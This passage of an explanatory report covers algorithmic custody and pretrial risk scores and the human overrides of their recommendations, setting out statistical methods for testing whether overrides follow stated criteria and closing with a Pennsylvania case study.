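# Human overrides of algorithmic custody recommendations: testing whether they follow the stated criteria

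## How custody scores and overrides work

A custody score is a number that a prison or court calculates from a fixed list of facts about a person to help decide whether to hold them and how securely. Rules assign a recommendation to each score, such as medium security or release before trial. Staff or judges can usually decide otherwise, and a final decision that differs from the recommendation is called an override. The Montana Department of Corrections, for instance, defines an override as a management decision to place someone at a different custody level from the one its scoring system indicates.

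Prisons introduced custody scores to remedy unguided judgement by staff. According to *Objective Prison Classification* (Hardyman and Austin, 2021), a guide for prison agencies, staff in the United States once classified prisoners on subjective or clinical impressions, with arbitrary and unreliable results. Courts ruled that prisons had to show their systems were not arbitrary and capricious. Starting in the 1970s, California and the federal Bureau of Prisons built the first systems that used numerical scoring. Overrides let staff use some of their own judgement again, under rules the agency writes down.

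### From points to a recommendation

The arithmetic behind a custody score can be simple. Under the D.C. Department of Corrections' manual for custody staff, *TRM Custody Classification Instrument* (2023), a case manager fills in a nine-item form within 72 hours of a person's arrival. The right-hand column below shows the scores for a hypothetical 28-year-old man.

| Item | Possible points | Example |
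|---|---|---|
| Severity of current offence | 1 to 7 | 3 (moderate) |
| Most severe conviction in past ten years | 0 to 7 | 3 (moderate) |
| Escapes and attempted escapes | 0 to 7 | 0 |
| Violence in custody in past ten years | 0 to 7 | 0 |
| Felony convictions in past ten years | 0 to 2 | 1 (one) |
| Alcohol and drug use in past five years | 0 to 3 | 1 (occasional) |
| Age | −2 to 1 | 0 |
| High-school diploma or equivalent | −1 or 0 | 0 (none) |
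| In work for at least a year at arrest | −1 or 0 | −1 (yes) |
| Total | | 7 |

The form recommends minimum custody for a total score of 4 or less, medium for 5 to 11, and maximum for 12 or more. It also recommends maximum custody for anyone with 10 or more points on the first four items, regardless of their score on the other five. The man in the example scores 7, so the form recommends medium custody. If he were 36 and had finished high school, he would score 4, and the recommendation would be minimum.

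Setting the cut-offs is as much a policy decision as a statistical one. A lower threshold for "high risk" catches more of the people who would go on to cause harm, but also more who would not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call the choice normative for that reason in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in the courts. New Mexico's prison agency set its cut-offs in 2003 by professional judgement and expert consultation, according to Severson, Guerin and colleagues (2024) in *New Mexico Corrections Department (NMCD) External Classification Validation Study*. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also found that most criminal-justice tools in use rely on older statistical methods rather than machine learning, and that many amount to a weighted checklist.

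### Decisions that use a score

Prisons use scores to set a person's security level, which determines the kind of prison they go to and how closely staff supervise them there. The usual levels in the United States are minimum, medium, close and maximum. Case managers or classification officers do the scoring and propose overrides, and someone more senior approves them. In Washington, the case manager makes a recommendation and a deputy director or their delegate decides, recording the reason for any refusal as required. A record of final custody levels therefore reflects the judgement of two people and omits overrides that the case manager wanted but the deputy director refused.

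Before trial, a judge decides whether to detain or release a defendant, and on what conditions. Many American courts use the Public Safety Assessment, which estimates how likely a defendant is to return to court and to avoid arrest in the meantime. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* has a grid that combines a score for missing court and a score for new criminal activity into a risk level from 1 to 5. The level goes up a step if the tool flags the defendant for violence. The judge may override the resulting recommendation on wide grounds. Fresno County's *Using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* states that a judge considers all relevant information, including the arguments of both lawyers. It is much harder to check a judge's decision against that standard than to check a case manager's against a printed list.

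At sentencing, a score can inform the choice between prison and a sentence in the community, but the judge still makes the final decision. Besides risk, judges weigh deterrence and retribution, which forecasts of reoffending don't measure. Some child-welfare agencies also use scores to help staff choose which families to investigate.

### Mandatory and discretionary overrides

Some overrides are mandatory and apply whenever a listed fact is present. In Washington, people cannot go to minimum custody if they have a current or past sex-offence charge, are held without bond or with bail above $50,000, have a minimum sentence of more than 15 years, or have a felony warrant or detainer (a request from another authority to hold them). For example, someone who scores 3 and has a felony warrant goes to medium custody.

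A discretionary override is one that a person chooses to make, for reasons that the policy allows. These reasons are the stated criteria. An override is upward if the decision is more restrictive than the recommendation and downward if it is less so. The Washington form has eight grounds for going up:

- known management problem
- suspected drug trafficker
- current escape threat
- serious violence threat
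- known gang affiliation
- prison disturbance or riot
- threat to a government official
- "other", with foreign nationals and high-profile cases as the examples

Case managers can propose a lower custody level than the score indicates on two grounds, good conduct during earlier time in custody and misconduct that was an isolated incident. They must tick every ground that applies, even when they propose no override. This is very useful for testing the overrides later, because the records also show who met a criterion but stayed at the level the score gave them.

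According to Hardyman and Austin, discretionary overrides should normally affect 5 to 15 per cent of a prison population, with about half raising the custody level and half lowering it. The total override rate can be far higher without excessive discretion because it also includes mandatory overrides. In New Mexico, Severson and colleagues found overrides in about 45 per cent of classification records, but 93 per cent of those overrides were mandatory. Discretionary overrides occurred in roughly 3 per cent of records, below the norm. An analysis that pooled the two kinds would therefore mostly describe how mandatory rules were applied.

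Pooling mandatory and discretionary overrides also makes comparisons between groups harder to interpret. In New Mexico, women, older people and non-Hispanic white people were more likely than others to have an upward override at their first classification. Nearly all overrides there were mandatory, so the pattern probably reflects who meets the override rules more than officers' judgment. Many people are moved to a higher level under the rules for medical or mental-health reasons, because some lower-security prisons lack the services they need. One officer told the researchers it was wrong to hold a man at a higher level merely because he was on insulin.

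Some agencies build mandatory rules into the recommendation itself. Under the New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), certain charges, such as first-degree robbery, lead to a recommendation against release if the defendant also faces a firearms charge. A judge who then detains the defendant has followed the recommendation. In a system that applied the rule after the recommendation, that detention would count as an upward override, so override rates from different places may not measure the same thing.

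### Why agencies allow overrides

A score can only use facts that are recorded for everyone and are common enough to study. For example, only 2 per cent of men in the New Mexico sample had any history of escape at first classification, too few for Severson and colleagues to estimate how well it predicts serious violence. Credible threats against government officials must be even rarer. If an officer learns of one, it would be odd to ignore it because the form has no line for it.

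Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the tool's prediction as *f*(*X*), where *X* stands for the recorded facts, such as age and criminal history. They write the judge's prediction as *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* stands for informative facts outside the data (their examples are remorse and a gang tattoo) and *ε* is noise, such as the judge's tiredness or a defendant's manner. An override that responds to *U* can improve on the score, while one that responds to *ε* makes the decision worse, or at best different for no reason. When an agency lists criteria for overrides, it is in effect trying to name the parts of *U* that should count.

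Overrides can also rest on grounds other than prediction. Many people believe the state should respond to each person as an individual, and *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) treats this as a basic reason for giving judges and caseworkers discretion. For example, a judge may think a defendant quite likely to reoffend but spare him prison out of mercy, because of an illness or a dying parent. Other overrides rest on legal duties, as in New Jersey, or on concern for reputation. Hardyman and Austin note that administrators often do not want celebrities or people from high-profile cases in low security, however small the risk of escape or violence. An override made for that reason can fully follow the stated criteria even though it has nothing to do with danger.

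### Why agencies worry about them

Discretion brings back the risks of inconsistency and bias that the score was meant to remove. Two case managers may interpret "known management problem" differently, so that a person's custody level depends on who handles the case. Officials may also, knowingly or not, see the same conduct as more threatening in one group than in another. Green, drawing on the political scientist Michael Lipsky, describes how front-line officials must treat everyone alike by following rules but must also respond to each case, and how each aim interferes with the other. He finds no objective answer to how much discretion is right.

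The override criteria can also overlap with the score. Hardyman and Austin define discretionary overrides as a way to account for factors that the scoring leaves out, but one of their examples is moving someone from medium to maximum custody because of the nature or severity of the current offence. The Washington form already assigns as many as 7 points for that offence, so an override based on it counts the offence twice, unless the officer knows something about the crime that the severity scale misses.

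Overrides can also be judged by their accuracy. Severson and colleagues counted rule violations among people whom New Mexico had placed above their scored level. People who scored Level II but were placed at Level III averaged 1.10 violations, compared with 2.41 for those who scored Level II and stayed there and 2.87 for those who both scored and lived at Level III. Stricter supervision may have reduced violations, but an average less than half that of people who stayed at Level II gives little support to the idea that the overridden group needed the higher level.

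The scores being overridden can themselves be imprecise. A common measure of a score's accuracy is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen person who went on to break the rules above one who did not. On this measure, a coin toss gets 0.5, a perfect score gets 1, and New Mexico's form for new arrivals got 0.58 for men, counting rule-breaking of any kind. The heavy use of overrides made even this figure hard to establish, because the researchers left out everyone whose placement did not match their score, which, with other exclusions, removed 66 per cent of the initial records. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges also override risk scores often, and that there is little evidence on when this improves decisions.

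### What is at stake

For a defendant before trial or at sentencing, an override can determine whether they go home. In prison, it affects daily life. Among new arrivals in New Mexico, 49 per cent of those at Levels I and II joined an education, treatment or similar programme within six months, compared with 23 per cent at Level III and 5 per cent at Level IV, where the sample was small. Differences between the prisoners may explain some of that gap, though officers in every focus group complained of too few programmes. Custody level can also affect release. *Uncertainty in Criminal Justice Algorithms* (2021), a study of Pennsylvania's scoring tool, reports that it is one of the factors in parole decisions there. Prisons review custody levels, every six months for most people in New Mexico, but a mistaken upward override can keep someone at too high a level for half a year. A mistaken downward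 override can endanger other prisoners and staff if the person turns out to be violent.

### Two questions about any set of overrides

One question is whether the stated criteria predict who gets an override. Another is whether membership of a group, such as a racial group, still predicts overrides when the score and those criteria are held fixed. People often treat these as a single question about fairness, but they can have different answers.

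Suppose 2,000 people have scores that recommend medium custody, 1,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B. In each group, 100 people are marked as a "current escape threat", which is the only permitted ground for moving anyone to higher custody. One prison's staff draw lots to move up one person in ten. In each group, they move about 10 of the 100 people marked as escape threats and 90 of the 900 others. An auditor who only compared the groups would find nothing wrong, even though nine in ten of the overrides have no permitted ground and nine in ten of the people marked as escape threats stay in medium custody.

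Staff at another prison move up only people with the tick, but they move up 80 of the 100 people with the tick in group A and 40 of the 100 in group B. Every override has a permitted ground, but a person with the tick is twice as likely to be moved up if they are in group A.

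## Comparing override rates at the same score

In an equal-score comparison, an analyst takes people who have the same score and checks whether staff override the recommendation more often for one group than another. At the second prison above, everyone had a score that led to a recommendation of medium custody, and staff moved 8 per cent of group A and 4 per cent of group B to a higher custody level. An analyst would see that difference without knowing the staff's reasons.

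Having a score makes human decisions easier to check. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (*Algorithms as discrimination detectors*, 2020) argue that discrimination can be very hard to detect when people make the decisions, and that algorithms require much more specificity than human decisions usually do. With a custody score, each person gets a recommendation based on written rules, so an analyst can count how often staff depart from it.

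### The null hypothesis

Let *O* be 1 if staff override the recommendation and 0 if they do not. Let *G* be the person's group, *S* their score and *L* the stated criteria they meet. The null hypothesis is that *O* is independent of *G* given *S* and *L*:

Pr(*O* = 1 | *G* = A, *S*, *L*) = Pr(*O* = 1 | *G* = B, *S*, *L*) for every score and every combination of criteria.

If overrides follow the stated criteria, a person's group does not help predict an override once we know their score and which criteria they meet. Any remaining group difference is an unexplained disparity.

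Fairness researchers call this condition conditional parity. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, showed that several earlier definitions of non-discrimination are special cases of it. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) describes the version relevant here, in which decisions do not differ between groups when people have the same legitimate features. Because the condition concerns rates, staff can violate it without intending to discriminate.

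### Deciding which cases to count

The analyst first removes people who fall under a mandatory override from both the count of overrides and the total, because staff had no choice about them. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and a mandatory rule covers 100 in group A and 400 in group B. Staff then choose to move up one in ten of the rest, or 90 people in A and 60 in B. Dividing by 1,000 gives rates of 9 per cent and 6 per cent, even though staff chose to override at the same rate in both groups.

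Grossman, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, took similar care with police searches in California. They started with 1,604,926 stops from 2022 and dropped those in which officers often have no discretion over searching, such as stops of people the officers knew to be on parole or wanted on a warrant. They also dropped consensual encounters and truancy stops, which left 1,516,316. Among these, they ignored searches made only because of an arrest, a search warrant or a similar routine ground.

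Upward and downward overrides need separate analyses. If staff move 5 per cent of group A up and 10 per cent down, and do the reverse for group B, the total override rate is 15 per cent in both groups, even though B fared worse. Each analysis should include only people whom staff could move in that direction, so the downward analysis should exclude anyone already recommended for minimum custody.

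### A worked example

Suppose that, after these exclusions, a prison has 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B. Each person has either a low or a high score. Neither score leads to a recommendation of maximum custody, so staff can move anyone to a higher level.

| Score | Group A: people | Group A: moved up | Group B: people | Group B: moved up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
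| High | 200 | 4 (2%) | 800 | 16 (2%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 84 (8.4%) | 1,000 | 56 (5.6%) |

Among low scorers, staff moved up people in group B twice as often as people in group A, and among high scorers the rates were the same. When all scores are combined, staff appear to favour B, because they moved up 8.4 per cent of A and 5.6 per cent of B. The odds of an upward override (people moved up divided by people not moved up) are 84 to 916 in A and 56 to 944 in B, so the odds ratio for B relative to A is 0.65.

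The overall rates mislead because staff override low scores much more often than high ones, and most people in group A have low scores. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) links conditional parity to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within subgroups.

To get a single figure for the whole prison, the analyst can pool the results from each score with the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio:

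OR = Σ(*a*ₛ*d*ₛ / *n*ₛ) ÷ Σ(*b*ₛ*c*ₛ / *n*ₛ)

Among people in group B with score *s*, *a*ₛ is the number staff moved up and *b*ₛ is the number they did not. The corresponding numbers for group A are *c*ₛ and *d*ₛ, and *n*ₛ is the total number of people with that score. For the low score, *ad*/*n* is 40 × 720 ÷ 1,000 = 28.8, and *bc*/*n* is 160 × 80 ÷ 1,000 = 12.8. For the high score, both are 3.136. The pooled odds ratio is 31.936 ÷ 15.936, or about 2.0, so people in B have about twice the odds of an upward override as people in A with the same score. If only one group has people with a particular score, that score adds nothing to either sum.

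The pooled figure combines an odds ratio of 2.25 at the low score with one of 1.0 at the high score. To estimate them separately, the analyst can use a logistic regression with an interaction between group and score:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* + *βG* + *γS* + *δ*(*G* × *S*)

where *p* is the chance of an upward override, *G* is 1 for group B and 0 for group A, and *S* is 1 for a high score and 0 for a low one. In the example, exp(*β*) is 2.25, the odds ratio at the low score, and exp(*β* + *δ*) is 1.0, the odds ratio at the high score. If *δ* were zero, the odds ratio would be the same at both.

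Staff moved up only 20 high scorers, so the estimate for them is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.3 to 3.0. The estimates for low and high scorers appear to differ, but the interaction is not statistically significant (its p-value is about 0.18). An analyst who dropped the interaction for that reason would report an odds ratio of about 2 for everyone, and readers would not learn that the whole disparity in these data comes from low scorers.

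A permutation test can show whether the disparity is likely to be chance. A computer shuffles the group labels among people with the same score, keeps the overrides fixed, and counts how many now belong to group B, repeating this thousands of times. If the null hypothesis is true, the labels are interchangeable within each score, so the real count should be similar to the shuffled counts. In the example, group B makes up 20 per cent of the low scorers and 80 per cent of the high scorers, so shuffling gives it an average of 24 of the 120 overrides at the low score and 16 of the 20 at the high score, or 40 in total. The real total is 56, and a gap that large would occur in fewer than one shuffle in a thousand.

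A small p-value does not mean a large disparity. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) criticises tests that give the statistical significance of a bias but not its magnitude. With enough records, a difference between 10.0 and 10.3 per cent would be significant, so an analyst should always report the rates as well as the p-value.

### Adding the stated criteria

So far, the example accounts for the score but not for the reasons staff may have had for their decisions. Suppose staff ticked "serious violence threat" for 100 of the 800 low scorers in group A and 50 of the 200 in group B. They moved up 80 per cent of the people with a tick in each group, and nobody else. This produces the same 80 and 40 overrides as before, but the disparity disappears when the analyst compares only people with a tick. The analyst can do this by separating people with and without the tick at each score, or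 by adding a term for the tick to the regression.

An analyst who didn't know about the ticks would have wrongly concluded that staff treated group B more harshly. This is omitted-variable bias, a false or distorted disparity caused by leaving out a legitimate factor the decision-maker saw. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, consider it normal in studies of discrimination. Analysts can rarely measure everything relevant to a decision, and most of what they miss is probably at least weakly correlated with group membership.

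But suppose that staff ticked the box twice as often for group B on the same evidence. Then the disparity is real, and comparing only people with the same tick hides it. Jung and colleagues call this included-variable bias, a term they take from the legal scholar Ian Ayres. The override records would look identical in both cases, so the analyst needs separate evidence on how staff decide when to tick the box.

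The standard example of included-variable bias is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. The company required a high-school diploma for some promotions, which excluded many Black employees, and the Court found that a diploma had little to do with how well people did the job. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues model the case in *Supporting Information for Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*. They give each employee an experience level *E* between 0 and 1. Employees with a diploma have a probability *E* of promotion, and those without one have no chance. Suppose 30 per cent of Black employees and 70 per cent of white employees have a diploma, with the same spread of experience in both groups. The company then promotes 15 per cent of Black employees and 35 per cent of white employees. The average gap between Black and white employees with the same experience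 is 20 percentage points, but it falls to zero if the analyst also holds the diploma fixed.

An analyst testing whether staff follow the stated override criteria should control for all of them, even bad ones. If the question is whether the criteria themselves are justified, controlling for them would assume the answer. For example, staff might apply a rule about gang affiliation exactly as written, although the rule mostly affects one group and does little to predict violence. The analyst can run the comparison both with and without these controls to see how much of the disparity the criteria account for.

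Either way, the records of who meets each criterion must be reliable. Staff who have already decided to move someone to a higher custody level may look for a criterion to justify it. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that decision-makers can game conditional parity, because a disparity counts as acceptable if a supposedly legitimate factor explains it. Washington reduces this problem somewhat by requiring case managers to tick every ground that applies.

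Analysts could instead use records that other people made earlier, such as incident reports, but these can be biased too. *A Causal Framework to Evaluate Racial Bias in Law Enforcement Systems* (2024) examines a similar problem in policing. If police treat racial groups differently in the same context, the cause may be their own decisions, how people report incidents to them, or both, and the comparison alone does not show which. In a prison, guards might write up one group more often for the same conduct. A case manager who relied on their reports would then move that group up more often, even if she treated every report alike.

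### How many people the test needs

Power is the chance that a test detects a difference that really exists. For 80 per cent power at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of people needed in each group is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two override rates. Telling 10 per cent from 15 per cent takes about 680 people per group. Telling 10 per cent from 12.5 per cent takes about 2,500.

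Groups of unequal size make the test weaker. The example has 800 low scorers in group A and 200 in group B. If staff had moved up 10 per cent of group A's low scorers and 15 per cent of group B's, the analyst would have had only about a 45 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

Many prisons will have too few discretionary overrides for a precise test. In New Mexico, they occurred in about 3 per cent of records. Distinguishing that rate from one half as high again, 4.5 per cent, would take about 2,500 people per group. Pooling across scores helps because each score no longer needs enough people for its own test. But an analyst who finds no significant disparity should report the confidence interval, so that readers can see how large a disparity is consistent with the data.

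Testing many groups separately increases the chance of a false alarm. Even if staff treated every group alike, an analyst who ran 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent level would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* recommends testing a group on its own only when there is already convincing reason to suspect bias against it, and testing the groups together otherwise.

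### Other explanations for a disparity

Besides omitted criteria, grouping different scores together can create a disparity. On the Washington form, medium custody covers totals from 5 to 11. Suppose staff move 4 per cent of people who score 5 to 8 and 16 per cent of people who score 9 to 11 to higher custody, regardless of group. If three-quarters of group A are in the lower range and three-quarters of group B are in the upper one, staff move up 7 per cent of group A and 13 per cent of group B. Comparing people with the same total removes this disparity but leaves fewer people in each comparison.

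The same score can correspond to different rearrest rates in different groups. In *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025) studied rearrests among roughly 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, scored by COMPAS, a widely used risk tool. Using a permutation test that shuffled race labels within each risk group, they found no significant racial difference in rearrest soon after release, but one emerged among low-risk defendants after about nine months. The difference remained among people with identical scores on the tool's ten-point scale. The researchers suggest that differences in housing, employment and social support may be responsible. Rearrest also depends on where police patrol and whom they stop, so these results do not establish a difference in behaviour.

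If a score understates one group's risk, staff who notice this may move members of that group up more often to correct it. Sex is a clearer example than race. Jung and colleagues note that women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a score that ignores sex will overstate women's risk. If staff moved up fewer women than men at the same score, their decisions might be more accurate than the recommendations, but they would still be breaking the rules if the policy did not allow overrides for that reason.

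### What a null result can miss

The prison that drew lots would pass a comparison of override rates at the same score, because its staff ignored the criteria for everyone. To detect that the criteria were ignored, the analyst has to test whether they predict overrides among people with the same score.

Disparities can also cancel out. If staff move up more of group B at low scores and more of group A at high scores, the pooled odds ratio may be close to 1, so it helps to look at each score separately even when the pooled result shows little disparity. Jung and colleagues found a pattern like this in New York police stops. Officers frisked Hispanic pedestrians more often than equally risky Black pedestrians when the risk was low, but less often when it was high.

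Biases at two stages of a process can also offset each other. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024), in *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, imagine a jury that convicts Black defendants more readily than white defendants, and prosecutors who bring weaker cases against Black people. Many of the Black defendants are then clearly innocent, which lowers the share of innocent Black defendants the jury convicts. The jury's bias raises that share, so it can end up the same for both groups.

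Custody scores could have a similar problem. If police arrest members of group B for conduct they would overlook in group A, group B's scores will overstate how dangerous its members are. Among people with the same score, staff who judged danger accurately would then move fewer from group B than from group A to higher custody. Equal override rates would mean staff were too harsh on group B.

An analyst can guard against some of these errors by adding an outcome test, which checks overrides against what people later did. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) proves that, under a common assumption, at least one of the two tests must be correct, so the conclusion is sound when both tests agree. The paper presents evidence that the assumption holds approximately in lending, education and criminal justice.

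### Risk-adjusted regression

Jung and colleagues propose a method that uses every recorded fact about a person but gives each fact only as much weight as it has in predicting risk. The analyst first estimates *μ*, the probability of the outcome that the decision is meant to address. For a police frisk, this is the probability that the officer would find a weapon. The analyst then compares how often decision-makers act against people from different groups with the same risk:

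Pr(*a* = 1 | *c*, *μ*) = logit⁻¹(*θ*꜀ + *g*(*μ*))

Here *a* is 1 if the officer frisks the person, *c* is the person's group, and the function *g* describes how frisks vary with risk. The function logit⁻¹ converts log-odds into a probability. The aim is to estimate *θ*꜀, the difference in the log-odds of being frisked between group *c* and a reference group at the same risk. An irrelevant factor such as hair colour would not improve the estimate of risk, so it could not account for a disparity.

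The researchers tried this on 2.2 million stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44 per cent of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57 per cent of Black pedestrians and 58 per cent of Hispanic pedestrians. The odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic pedestrians as for white pedestrians. When the researchers controlled for everything officers recorded before the frisk, this ratio fell to about 1.2. When they controlled only for estimated risk, it rose to about 2.

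The risk-adjusted ratio was higher than the raw one because the white pedestrians were more likely to have a weapon. The estimated chance was 2.7 per cent for white pedestrians, 1.5 per cent for Black pedestrians and 1.7 per cent for Hispanic pedestrians. The ordinary regression gave a lower figure because it controlled for factors such as "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for some racial groups but which did little to predict weapons.

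The researchers also simulated 10 million stops in which the decision to frisk did not depend directly on race. Because the simulated officers responded to factors that correlated with race but not with risk, the odds of being frisked were still 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians as for white pedestrians at the same risk. Ordinary regression showed almost no disparity, while risk-adjusted regression came very close to the true figures. This result supports risk-adjusted regression as a measure of unjustified effects, but it also means that a risk-adjusted disparity is not evidence of intent.

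The method is harder to apply to custody overrides. An officer who frisks someone learns whether they had a weapon, but when staff move a prisoner to higher custody, nobody can observe how he would have behaved at the recommended level (the selective labels problem). To estimate his risk at that level, the analyst has to assume that he would have behaved like people with similar records who stayed there.

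Many overrides also rest on grounds other than risk, such as a prisoner's medical needs. Jung and colleagues allow the analyst to add such factors as separate controls, as they did with the location of police stops. When they controlled for location, the odds ratio for Hispanic pedestrians fell from 1.9 to 1.6, and the ratio for Black pedestrians stayed at about 2.0. But they acknowledge that such controls can bring back included-variable bias.

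Risk-adjusted regression also does not test whether staff follow the stated criteria. Staff who moved people to higher custody levels strictly according to their risk could pass it while ignoring every reason for an override on the agency's list.

### Sensitivity analysis

Analysts cannot be sure that the records include everything staff knew, but a sensitivity analysis shows how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to change the conclusion. In the example, staff moved up 10 per cent of low scorers in group A and 20 per cent in group B. Suppose an unrecorded but legitimate reason makes an override three times as likely and applies to 10 per cent of low scorers in group A. To explain the whole disparity, it would have to apply to 70 per cent of low scorers in group B, or to 31 per cent if it made an override ten times as likely.

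A rare factor can't account for a large disparity, even if staff always act on it. Suppose 5 per cent of low scorers in group B had made credible threats against officials, nobody in group A had, and staff moved up everyone who had made such threats. If staff also moved up 10 per cent of the other low scorers in each group, the override rate would be 14.5 per cent in group B and 10 per cent in group A.

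Jung and colleagues ran a more complex version of this analysis for the police stops. They assumed a hidden factor that could triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, and they let it have any prevalence in each racial group. Even then, Black and Hispanic pedestrians had higher odds of a frisk than white pedestrians at the same risk. To check whether tripling was a reasonable limit, they deleted 20 items about the circumstances of the stop from their simulated data. The range of results from the remaining data still included the true disparity.

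The paper's supporting information describes a newer approach that does not require the analyst to imagine a particular factor. The analyst sets a limit on the average difference between people's true and estimated risks, and a computer finds the largest and smallest disparities that fit both that limit and the observed outcomes. The analyst can then raise the limit until the range of possible disparities includes zero.

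None of these methods can determine from the data how large the hidden factor or the error is. Jung and colleagues suggest assuming that no hidden factor has a stronger effect than the strongest recorded one. That limit may be too low for custody overrides, since agencies allow them partly so that staff can act on unusual facts that the form leaves out.

### Which factors are legitimate

Statistics alone can't determine which factors belong in *L*. *The Fairness Field Guide* describes a factor as legitimate if ethics, the law or both can justify it, which leaves much room for disagreement. Jung and colleagues give the example of postcodes. Because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, a postcode can stand in for race, and controlling for it may conceal discrimination. But a postcode may also contain relevant information, in which case leaving it out creates omitted-variable bias.

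Grossman and colleagues believe that researchers often control for too much. An analyst who includes a factor in an ordinary regression implicitly accepts that race did not motivate its use, and so will not detect an official who discriminates through an apparently neutral factor. Jung and colleagues include race in their risk estimates because leaving out a group characteristic can make the estimates less accurate, but Grossman and colleagues warn that including it could hide discrimination by officials who treat race itself as a sign of danger.

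The US Supreme Court has interpreted the constitutional guarantee of equal protection to mean that the state should treat "similarly situated" people alike. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues trace this phrase through several cases in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025). In one, *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Court held that defendants who allege racially selective prosecution must show that prosecutors spared similarly situated people of another race. The phrase doesn't specify which similarities matter. Nguyen and colleagues also found that some American policies on risk tools contradict each other about which demographic features a tool may use.

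*Machine learning fairness notions* recommends leaving the choice of factors to legal or subject experts, while *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* expects courts to decide which factors are reasonable and how large a disparity is unlawful. For custody overrides, the agency has already chosen the factors by publishing its criteria. Analysts can test whether staff follow those criteria, but a court or legislature may still decide that one of them is unjustified.

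## Prison security levels in Pennsylvania

The Pennsylvania Department of Corrections has used the Pennsylvania Additive Classification Tool, or PACT, since 1991 to decide how securely to hold each person in its prisons. The tool's score corresponds to one of five custody levels, which staff can override. The Department keeps the formula secret. In 2021, Swarup Dhar, Vanessa Massaro, Darakhshan Mir and Nathan Ryan used prison records to reconstruct how the tool works and to model who receives overrides. Theirs is one of few such studies of prison overrides, but its design cannot show whether staff follow the Department's criteria.

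### The tool and its levels

Level 1 is community corrections, for people on parole outside prison. Levels 2 to 5 are minimum, medium, close and maximum custody. Supervision increases most between levels 3 and 4, from "frequent, direct supervision" to continuous supervision.

The Pennsylvania Department of Corrections' *Reception and Classification* (2021) requires staff to give each new arrival a temporary level within two working days. Reception centres normally complete the full classification within 30 working days, and staff repeat it every year. The inputs to the first classification include the severity of the current offence, criminal history and an "institutional adjustment" score, but the researchers could not find out how officials calculate that score.

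### The override rules

*Analysis of the Pennsylvania Additive Classification Tool* (Dhar, Massaro and colleagues, 2021) quotes definitions from the Department's 2011 procedures manual. An override is a change to the PACT level because of "aggravating or mitigating factors that are not considered on the PACT instrument". Administrative overrides come from law or agency policy and are "mandatory in nature", so staff must apply them where appropriate. Other overrides are discretionary. The factors the researchers identified in the Department's documents include gang membership, the nature of the offence and treatment needs.

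One rule in the public part of the 2021 manual fits the definition of an administrative override well. Staff must assign level 4 or 5 to anyone they identify as a sexual predator within the prison. If such a person scores level 3, staff must move him up, although they use judgement in deciding who is a predator.

Other administrative overrides involve much more choice. A person serving a life sentence can apply to work outside the prison after at least 15 years if, among other conditions, he scores in the level 2 range and has never escaped from an adult prison. The staff of his unit vote on the case, which then goes through the prison's managers and a regional deputy to the Secretary of Corrections, who must give written permission. The Pennsylvania Department of Corrections calls this an "administrative override", although nobody has to grant it. *Uncertainty in Criminal Justice Algorithms*,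 a companion paper by the same four researchers, gives another administrative reason, the number of available beds, which is not a fact about the prisoner. Even a record that labelled each override as administrative or discretionary would therefore not cleanly separate the decisions staff had to make from those they chose to make.

### The withheld formula

The 2021 manual's table of contents lists about ten pages on overrides and a form for recording them. Both are in the section on PACT, but in the public copy a confidentiality notice replaces the entire section. In *C. Picarella Jr. v. DOC*, which reached the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania in 2021, Picarella had asked for the documents that determine custody levels, including the scoring instruments. The Department released a redacted copy of the policy but withheld the PACT section, citing an exemption for personal security in the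 state's public-records law.

If the agency discloses each person's score, an analyst can compare override rates among people with the same score, such as level 3, without knowing the formula that produced it. Withholding the override criteria is a bigger problem than withholding the formula, because the analyst then cannot check whether an override was made on permitted grounds.

Under one part of the Department's definition, overrides are supposed to rest on factors that PACT leaves out. Only someone who knows what the PACT formula includes can check this. Dhar and colleagues used escape history to model both the PACT level and the overrides. If PACT already gives points for past escapes, moving someone to a higher level because of them does not meet the definition.

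Secrecy might stop prisoners from tailoring their conduct or answers to the form, but most of the known inputs are facts about the past that prisoners can no longer change. The D.C. Department of Corrections publishes its points, cut-offs and grounds for overrides. Pennsylvania could publish its override criteria while keeping the formula secret.

### Rebuilding the inputs

The researchers asked the Department for data in July 2018, originally to study parole, and received it nine months later. It covered more than 280,000 people, of whom 146,793 had been in prison in at least one of five sample years between 1997 and 2017. For the 2021 study, they used only the data on people in prison in 2017. About equal numbers of them were Black and white, although Black people made up about 11 per cent of the state's population.

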